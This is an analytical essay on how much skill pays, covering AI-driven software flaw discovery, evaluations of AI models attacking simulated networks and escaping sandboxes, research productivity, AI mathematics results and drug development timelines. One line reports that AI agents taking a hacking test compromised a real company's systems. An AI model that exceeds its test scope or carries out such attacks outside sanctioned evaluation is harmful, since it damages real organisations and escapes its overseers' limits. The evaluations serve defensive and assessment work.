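Automated random testing, or fuzzing, needs less understanding. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of odd inputs and records which ones crash it. It can run day and night, but it tends to miss flaws that only a very unusual input will trigger. If a flaw appears only when a 32-bit number in a file has one particular value, a purely random test will hit it about once in 4.3 billion tries. Someone reading the code may simply see the value written there. (Good fuzzers improve on pure chance by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the program and altering those.)

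Finders can also reason about the states a program can get into. A program's state is everything it holds in memory at a given moment, and many flaws appear only in states that the programmers thought impossible. For instance, one part of a program may delete data that another part is still using. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a 15-year-old flaw in the Firefox browser that appeared only when several rare conditions in distant parts of the program coincided. Anthropic released the Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding flaws.

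AI systems can now combine these methods. They read the code, guess where it might fail, write a test and run it.

### Why skill pays so well here

Someone who suspects a flaw can often find out within minutes whether a test triggers it. This quick check matters a lot for AI systems that make confident mistakes. Mozilla tried AI code audits with models such as GPT-4, but the audits raised too many false alarms to be practical. Its newer system discards any suspected flaw that the model can't reproduce by running a test.

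The work is also easy to divide among many copies of a model. Mozilla ran many copies at once, each on a different file. And a single flaw in a popular program may affect every computer that runs it.

An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender wants to find them all. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the chance for each flaw rises to 3 per cent, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 95 per cent. A defender who is 99 per cent likely to find each flaw still has about a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one.

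Layers of defence make the returns to skill steeper, because they stop mediocre attackers much more often than excellent ones. Mozilla notes that one serious flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website's code in a "sandbox", a process with few permissions. An attacker who gets into the sandbox needs another flaw to get out. If an attack needs a flaw in each of three layers, and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each, the attack works 12.5 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance at each, it works 73 per cent of the time.

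### What software maintainers have counted

Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws in Firefox each month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos had found 271 of the April flaws for a single release of the browser. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. It didn't check how many an attacker could exploit, because it rates flaws by the kind of crash they cause and assumes an attacker could exploit them.

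The jump was not due to the model alone. Mozilla was improving its search system during the same months, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. But Firefox was already one of the more thoroughly tested programs in the world, so the count suggests that earlier methods had missed many vulnerabilities.

Mythos had less dramatic results on curl, a data-transfer program that runs on over twenty billion devices and systems. Its maintainer, Stenberg (2026), describes a scan of about 178,000 lines of code in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, along with about twenty ordinary bugs. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg thought new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find. He saw no sign that Mythos was much better than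 its predecessors and called the excitement "primarily marketing".

The reports kept coming instead of levelling off. A month later, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that 18 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. In October he reported another 22 in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, including one serious enough for him to bring the release forward. Those 40 are more than a fifth as many as the 188 that curl had published in its whole history up to May. More people were searching, too. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, Stenberg put the rate of security reports at a little over double that of 2025, though many turned out to describe harmless bugs or unclear documentation.

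Tests with planted flaws also let researchers count misses. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' automatic systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had inserted. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of these and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

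### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

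OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and trials run by experts. In those trials, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on its own evaluation, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest class, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In one challenge Astra took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had turned the sandbox off.

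The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". The claim about well-protected systems rests mainly on OpenAI's own trials, and a company can also use an alarming rating to promote its product.

Irregular's labels of easy, medium and hard don't seem to match what was difficult for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones. So it would be risky to treat the zero at the Elite level as a ceiling, or to guess how much more skill the next model would need to solve any challenges at that level.

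### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets models try to take them over.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
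| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

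In a long attack, small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time, and one that finished 6 times in 10 about 98.4 per cent. Cutting the failure rate per step by slightly more than half would therefore double the number of completed attacks. But ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and succeeded nine times in total, the later one would get at least six of those successes by luck about 18 per cent of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one couldn't, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

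AISI also tracks progress on shorter tasks, measured by how long they take human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time while processing at most 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text). In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months (growing about 2.8-fold a year), and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (about 5.9-fold a year). Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

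By that point the test was becoming too easy. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest, so the exact doubling time is less certain than the direction of the trend.

AISI designed the Zero Energy range to be much harder. It took five months to build, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and had strong protections and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

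On Irregular's test, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 15 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, 38 per cent. On AISI's test, Zero Energy, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent between the same two models. Zero Energy seems to have a skill threshold somewhere between the two models' levels.

### Defended networks in the real world

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching or responding, and the range lacked an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach internal services more directly than AISI had intended.

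Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helped review the range's design, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He said it was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

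OpenAI acknowledges that AI agents taking one of its hacking tests compromised the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

So far, criminals seem to have gained more from cheaper attacks than from exceptional skill. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* explains that the attackers were using familiar weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

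### When more searching stops paying

In *Fuzzing* (2020), the security researchers Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk tested how adding machines affects a random search for software flaws. They ran two leading fuzzers, the tools that carry out such searches, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines found the same flaws twice as fast, but finding more flaws in the same time took exponentially more machines, so each new flaw might require doubling the number.

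Suppose a fuzzer triggers one flaw in 1 of every 10 random tests, another in 1 of 100, another in 1 of 1,000, and so on. A million tests will find about six flaws, and finding the seventh will take about ten million. A rival with the same fuzzer can find the same six by running a million tests.

This law may only partly limit reasoning models, because Böhme and Falk held the method fixed and added only machines. A better method can find each flaw in fewer tries. Suppose a model needs only the square root of the number of tries that random testing needs for each flaw. A million tries will then find about twelve flaws instead of six, and random testing would need a trillion tries to match that. But the number of tries the model needs still grows exponentially, since each further flaw takes about three times as many as the one before.

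So returns to effort can flatten quickly while returns to skill stay high. Mozilla's results fit this, because some of the flaws its AI system found had survived years of fuzzing. One involved something as simple as a table with over 65,535 rows. Stenberg's remark that flaws in curl were getting harder to find also fits, as does the later surge in reports, since better models and new ways of using them kept arriving. These counts can't show how steeply the effort needed to find each new flaw rises for any one model, because the models, the code and the number of people searching were all changing at once.

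### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

The security analyst Dan Geer asked in a 2014 speech whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair leaves attackers noticeably less to find if flaws are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense.

Eric Rescorla had raised the same doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, published in 2005. He studied public records of vulnerabilities and couldn't rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, as they would if repairs barely reduced the number left. Because announcing a flaw also tells attackers about it, he questioned whether searching for flaws was worthwhile.

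A year later, in *Milk or Wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reported evidence for the more hopeful view. They studied 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. About 62 per cent had been in the code since the start of the period. Reports of these old flaws became rarer, but slowly, and the typical old flaw survived at least 2.6 years.

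How many flaws remain to be found may depend on how good the searchers are. Suppose programmers add 100 new flaws to a program each year, and searchers find and repair a fifth of all the flaws present. The number of flaws settles at 500, where repairs equal additions. If better tools let the searchers repair four-fifths each year, it settles at 125. A supply that seems endless with one generation of tools could become quite small with the next, provided that someone makes the repairs and the new code is no worse.

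The counts from 2026 show that there were more vulnerabilities than many maintainers had realised, but not that the number is unlimited. Mozilla admits that it hasn't yet found all of those in Firefox. The clearest sign that vulnerabilities are sparse would be if better and better models found fewer and fewer of them in code that hardly changed.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for flaws. Suppose one finder reports 100 flaws and another, working independently, reports 80, with 20 in common. The second finder caught a fifth of the flaws that the first had found. If that finder caught a fifth of all the flaws, the total is

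100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400.

Together they have found 160 different flaws, so about 240 remain. Chance alone could easily shift the estimated total by about 60 in either direction.

A larger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. If the program had 1,000 flaws, all equally hard to find, the two finders would have only about 8 in common. But if both tended to find the easy ones, they might have 20 in common, and the estimate of 400 would be far too low. The formula also doesn't count flaws that neither finder could have recognised, since another 600 of those would leave all three counts unchanged.

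The estimate can also be too high, since a fuzzer and a careful reader may find such different flaws that very few overlap. With two copies of the same AI model, the estimate can be far too low, because they tend to find the same flaws. Their large overlap will suggest that hardly any flaws are left, even if a different model could find many more.

Security depends on how much the flaws defenders find overlap with those attackers find. A defender who repairs 160 flaws gains little if attackers find only the other 240. But if attackers later use similar models, they will mostly rediscover flaws the defender has already fixed. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best freely downloadable models trailed the leading ones by four to seven months in hacking. Defenders with early access to a leading model may have about that long to search for flaws before similar skill is available to nearly everyone.

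### Ceilings that defenders can build

Programmers can change software to limit what even the most skilled hackers can do to it. The simplest way is patching, which means repairing known flaws. Finding flaws can be much quicker than fixing them, since someone has to write, review and test each repair. A patch also protects only the computers that install it, and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours instead of days, which many will find difficult.

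Defenders can also remove whole classes of flaws. Many serious vulnerabilities occur because a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 per cent in five years, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in such languages. Old code remains a problem because rewriting it is slow, and no language stops a programmer from giving the wrong person access to a file.

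Design changes can have a similar effect. Security researchers had found several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by altering certain shared objects, so Mozilla locked those objects by default. Mozilla later saw in its logs that AI models had tried this route many times and failed. Greater skill at this technique no longer helped, although the models could still look for other routes.

Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee. Programmers specify exactly what a program should do, then construct a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the code does it. In 2009 a team completed such a proof for about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, after roughly 20 person-years of work. At that rate, proving curl correct would take about 400 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work, because a computer can check a proof as quickly as it can check an attack.

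Even a perfect proof relies on assumptions. Faulty hardware can break them, and the program's specification may contain a mistake. Proven software can also run on a badly configured network, or its owner may give a password to a stranger. The experts who built Zero Energy spent months securing it and still got a router setting wrong.

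## The unequal output of scientists and inventors

A hacker can test an attack within minutes, but scientists may wait years to learn whether a discovery matters. Most of the evidence about skill in science therefore comes from whole careers, and their output varies enormously. In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every hundred authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this law implies that the 6 per cent of authors with at least ten papers write about 45 per cent of the total.

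The output of scientists and inventors is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of them produces a large share of the total. This does not by itself show that a little more intelligence is worth a great deal in science. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) takes differences in output seriously but warns that people often overstate them.

### Small advantages that multiply

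Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, reported that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. Nobody runs a mile fifty times as fast as anyone else in the laboratory. William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, suggested that a paper has to clear a series of hurdles, so that small advantages multiply. (He later promoted eugenics, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his views about heredity.)

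*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, lists his eight hurdles. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes that a journal wants. If the chances of clearing them are *p*₁ to *p*₈, output is proportional to

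*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈.

Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at each of eight hurdles produces about 26 times the average output, because the advantages multiply (1.5⁸). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. So the logarithm of output roughly follows a bell curve, and output itself has a long tail of very productive people.

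A 26-fold gap in results therefore doesn't require a 26-fold gap in ability. It doesn't require much of a gap in intelligence either, since the last two hurdles are mostly about coping with rejection. At one university mentioned in the post, the person with the most grants had also had the most applications turned down. If intelligence helps with only three of the eight hurdles, being 50 per cent better at those three multiplies output by about 3.4.

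The model also has a performance ceiling, because nobody can clear a hurdle more than 100 per cent of the time. Its height depends on how often ordinary researchers already succeed.

| Average chance at each hurdle | Ideas that become papers | Output of a perfect researcher, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 256 times |
| 67% | 4% | 26 times |
| 80% | 17% | 6 times |
| 90% | 43% | 2.3 times |

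If the average chance of success is 67 per cent, a person who is 50 per cent better at everything already succeeds every time. A machine could still outperform that person by starting with more ideas, but this table holds the number of ideas fixed.

One very low factor makes the whole product low. Someone who is brilliant at seven hurdles but clears the eighth one time in a hundred will publish very little. As a reader of the post points out, people get around this by collaborating. A machine with one serious weakness could do the same with human colleagues.

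Shockley noticed that the best researchers earned perhaps 50 to 100 per cent more than the average while producing ten times as much. He wanted managers to hire the most productive researchers, but the figures also show that these researchers received little of the gain from their extra output.

### Talented children and what became of them

To find out whether ability causes any of this inequality, researchers need a measure of ability from before the careers began. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, the source of Sotala's patent figures, has followed American children who did exceptionally well on university entrance tests before they turned 13.

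*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, by Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, followed up two groups identified as children, about 1,650 people in the top 1 per cent in mathematical ability. Of these, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university. Together, the participants had published 7,572 refereed articles, won 681 patents and received $358 million in grants, though grants are an input to research as well as a reward for it.

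Sotala's figures showed that higher scores went with more patents even within the top 1 per cent, but the scores leave a lot unexplained. Medical Xpress (2016) describes a follow-up of 259 students from another talent programme, all in the top 1 in 10,000. About 37 per cent had earned doctorates, and 9 per cent held a patent by the age of 40. That patent share is less than half that of the similarly selected group Sotala cites, so differences in region, period or choice of career may also matter a great deal.

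*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) had a better measure for mathematics. It tracked 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants try six hard problems worth a total of 42 points. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

Each extra point at the Mathematical Olympiad was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A lead of 11 points, one standard deviation, therefore corresponds to about a third more publications and nearly 60 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems best predicted later success. In a later paper, *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang argue that Olympiads in other sciences also give a strong signal of talent.

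This is good evidence that ability keeps mattering among people who are already exceptional. But part of the effect comes from who stays in mathematics, since the publication figures include contestants who left and published nothing. Olympiad problems also differ from research problems because they are known to have solutions, and contestants have only a few hours to solve them, without books or colleagues.

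Agarwal and Gaule found that a gold medallist from the Olympiad was fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the top ten mathematics departments. That ratio depends on very few people, because only about nine of the contestants, or 0.2 per cent, won the Fields Medal. The prize also goes to at most four people every four years, so a fiftyfold difference in the chance of winning could come from a much smaller difference in the work.

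A contestant's country also mattered a lot. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that this gap is about as large as the one between contestants who scored 13 points apart at the Olympiad. They can't say how much of it comes from weaker universities, the need to earn money sooner or different interests.

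### A stable factor and a lot of luck

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate luck from whatever stays the same about a scientist. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel prize in physics for his first paper, and John Fenn won the chemistry prize for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

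In their model, a paper receives *Q* × *p* citations. The potential of the project is *p*, which every scientist draws at random from the same distribution, and *Q* is a fixed number for each scientist.

Luck, *p*, varies far more than *Q*, with a variance of 0.93 on a logarithmic scale against 0.21. A paper one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times the citations, whereas a physicist one standard deviation above average in *Q* gets about 1.6 times as many per paper. Luck thus explains about 82 per cent of the variance in a single paper's citations on the logarithmic scale.

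Over a career, most of the luck averages out. A typical physicist in the sample wrote about 28 papers, so the variance of their average luck is 0.93/28, or about 0.03, much less than the 0.21 for *Q*. A long record is therefore fairly strong evidence about its author, but one famous paper is only weak evidence.

Writing more papers is a poor substitute for a higher *Q*. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 needs at least 100 papers before one of them can be expected to reach 30 citations, while a physicist with a *Q* of 10 and the same number of papers can expect the most cited one to reach about 250. Doubling the number of papers adds about 7 citations to the first physicist's most cited paper and more than 50 to the second's, a gain of only about a fifth in both cases. If AI research followed the same pattern, running twice as many copies of a mediocre system would improve its best discovery much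 less than doubling the quality of every project.

However, *Q* is not an intelligence score. Sinatra and colleagues don't know what it consists of, and they say the mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected other characteristics of a scientist. Education, employer and field could all contribute. Their main sample also leaves out people who gave up research early, so it can't show how much luck affected who stayed.

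### Success that breeds success

Heavy tails can appear even when everyone is equally able. In a simple model, 1,000 identical researchers each start with one grant. Each new grant goes to a researcher chosen at random, with probability proportional to the number of grants they already have. After many rounds, the luckiest tenth will hold about a third of all the grants.

The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of cumulative advantage the Matthew effect. In 2018, Thijs Bol and colleagues found that young researchers in the Netherlands who narrowly won an early grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed it, although the two groups must have been almost equally good when they applied.

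Sinatra and colleagues' results limit how much this can explain. Physicists' papers after a great success had no more citations than the ones before it, which suggests that the success didn't make their later papers better or more famous. But success may still bring the money to write more papers. And an advantage from the start, such as a well-connected supervisor, would look exactly like a high *Q*.

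The unexpected death of a star scientist provides another test, because little else changes at the same time. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 such deaths among eminent life scientists. The output of the scientists' collaborators, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed lower. So the stars had been helping their collaborators, who still produced most of what they had before.

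Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen later studied how the deaths of 452 stars affected their whole fields. Collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, but outsiders published about 8 per cent more, and an unusually large share of their new papers became highly cited. The stars seem to have kept some good work out of their fields while they were alive, so their publication lists overstate what science would have lost without them.

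Different people also tend to make the same discoveries. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and in 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If a rival would have made a discovery two years later, the first person's contribution is two years of its benefits, however many citations it receives. Those two years may be a modest gain for science, but they could be worth far more to a company that wins a patent or an army with a new weapon.

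### Why the stars don't settle the total

Even if ability alone explained why the best scientists do so well, a million more like them would not necessarily make science advance a million times as fast. In a pond with 100 fish, for example, nine anglers might catch five fish each while a tenth, an expert, catches 50. Replacing the nine with equally good experts couldn't raise the total catch from 95 to 500, because there are only 100 fish.

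Thorstad uses fishing to explain why good ideas become harder to find. The easy fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. He cites figures showing that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded over forty approved new medicines in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Tougher safety rules probably explain some of that fall. Rich countries also spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent.

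The best-known study of the problem is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They treat growth as research effort multiplied by research productivity. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, held steady from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose 18-fold. Across the American economy, they found research productivity halved about every 13 years.

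Thorstad applies these findings to the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow even as the machines doing the research get better. He argues that people who predict such rapid growth need much stronger evidence than they have given, though he doesn't claim that it is physically impossible.

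The chip figures are less damaging to the hypothesis than they seem, though. Doubling every two years for forty-three years gives 21.5 doublings, roughly a three-million-fold improvement. If the 18-fold rise in effort is spread evenly over those doublings, each took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If each doubling of an AI system's ability also doubled the research it could do, each would take about 57 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would accelerate.

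By contrast, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy implies that each doubling of productivity takes eight or nine times as much research effort as the last. If machines only doubled the research effort each time, each doubling of productivity would take longer than the one before. We don't know which case is more like AI research. A transistor count doesn't measure intelligence, and both calculations assume that only research effort is scarce.

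One possible reason for the decline is the growing "burden of knowledge" described by Benjamin Jones, who built the model of research tasks discussed earlier. He has argued that researchers have to learn more before they can add anything new. In American patent records, he found that the age at which inventors got their first patent was rising by more than half a year per decade, while teams grew larger and their members more specialised.

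An AI system could avoid much of this burden because it can read an entire literature, and each new copy starts with everything the original learned. These advantages don't help if the easy ideas have already been found, though a more skilled researcher may be able to find ideas that nobody could reach before. Falling research productivity therefore reflects how hard progress is for humans, which may not be a good guide to how hard it will be for machines.

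### What AI has done in mathematics

AI's clearest research successes so far have been in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that had defeated every AI system. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because Epoch corrected the test in June 2026 and Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50. But the corrections can hardly account for such a large rise.

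These are still set problems, like those at the Olympiad, and new results are better evidence about research. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model was behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

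Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is very strong evidence that a proof is correct, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Outside mathematicians had no time to examine most of the collection before the first news reports appeared, so it's too early to count it as 722 discoveries.

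Even a perfect proof may have little value. Lean can't be used to judge whether a theorem is important, or whether an expert could have proved it in an afternoon but never bothered. By Lotka's measure, which counts publications, the model is already one of the most productive mathematicians in history. That might not mean much, because among the physicists Sinatra and colleagues studied, those with a low *Q* gained little from publishing many papers.

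AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out much the same.

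In Shockley's terms, the agents were good at working on a problem but fell short at some other hurdle. Two cases are too few to show how common this is. The original authors may also have favoured their own way of answering the question, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the experiment covered the part of research that tests like FrontierMath leave out, in which nobody yet has an answer to compare with.

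Whether success in mathematics will spread to other sciences depends largely on how much work it takes to check an idea. Suppose that 1 per cent of a system's ideas are right. If a computer can check each one with almost no effort, the system can produce 1,000 ideas and keep the ten good ones. If each check takes a month in a laboratory, finding those ten takes 1,000 months of work. A system whose ideas are right 10 per cent of the time would need only 100 months to find ten.

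So better judgement may be more useful in biology than in mathematics, because every wrong idea that a biologist avoids saves an experiment. But it is also harder to acquire in biology. A system can practise on millions of proofs and learn at once which ones work, while a biologist may wait years to find out whether a project was a good choice. Software and some theoretical work can be checked easily, much as proofs can. But even mathematicians cannot quickly test whether a research programme will succeed, as Hamilton's approach to the Poincaré conjecture showed.

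## Turning better designs into working things

A computer can check a proof in minutes, but nobody can tell from a design alone whether a pill will help patients or an engine will last for years. Someone has to make the pill or engine and test it, which can take years.

### From computation to artefact

Most physical products go through the same six steps, and often through the middle ones several times.

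| Step | What skill can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate | The search for a promising design | Taking measurements that the simulation needs |
| Make a sample | The choice of recipe and settings | Heating, growing and waiting for materials |
| Test | The choice of tests and the analysis | The test itself, such as a year of treatment |
| Revise | The hunt for the fault, and the number of rounds | Making and testing the new version |
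| Manufacture | The planning of the production line | Putting up the building and installing machines |
| Gain approval | The paperwork | Collecting the evidence and waiting for the regulator |

The drug rentosertib shows how uneven the steps can be. The company Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, using AI to pick the protein to block and design the molecule that blocks it. Insilico's own paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that going from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate took about 18 months. Traditional methods would have taken three to four years, according to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026).

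The final trial alone will take about twice as long as that design work. It began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Each of the 320 patients takes part for 52 weeks, and a better molecule doesn't shorten that period. Better planning might shorten the rest of the trial, much of which is probably spent finding patients.

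Regulatory approval adds to the wait. The Japanese company Takeda announced in December 2025 that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had succeeded in its final trials. The drug has priority review, but Takeda doesn't expect an FDA decision until the first quarter of 2027.

### Speed and quality

If a drug programme takes ten years and 30 per cent of that time is spent thinking, infinitely fast thought would only shorten it to seven years.

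Now suppose thinking stays slow but produces better candidates, so that 50 per cent of them succeed instead of 10 per cent. A company then needs, on average, two programmes per successful drug instead of ten, but each programme still takes ten years.

When trial capacity is the limit, designing better drug candidates yields more drugs than designing candidates faster. If there are only enough patients and hospitals to test 100 candidates a decade, and 10 would normally succeed, a designer whose candidates succeed five times as often gets 50 drugs. A designer who is only faster still gets 10, because the extra candidates must wait for the same trials. But for someone who is already ill, a drug that arrives three years sooner could be worth more than several that arrive too late.

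The real success rate is close to the lower figure. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that regulators approve only around 12 per cent of drug candidates, a share that has changed little in decades. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, so better candidates could save a great deal of money.

### How AI-designed drugs have fared

New drugs usually go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 gives the first real sign of whether the drug works, and Phase 3 checks this in many more patients. By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

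| Drug | Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Two in Phase 3, with 693 and 1,108 patients | Symptoms fell by at least 90% in 61.3% and 51.9% of patients, against 5% and 4% on placebo |
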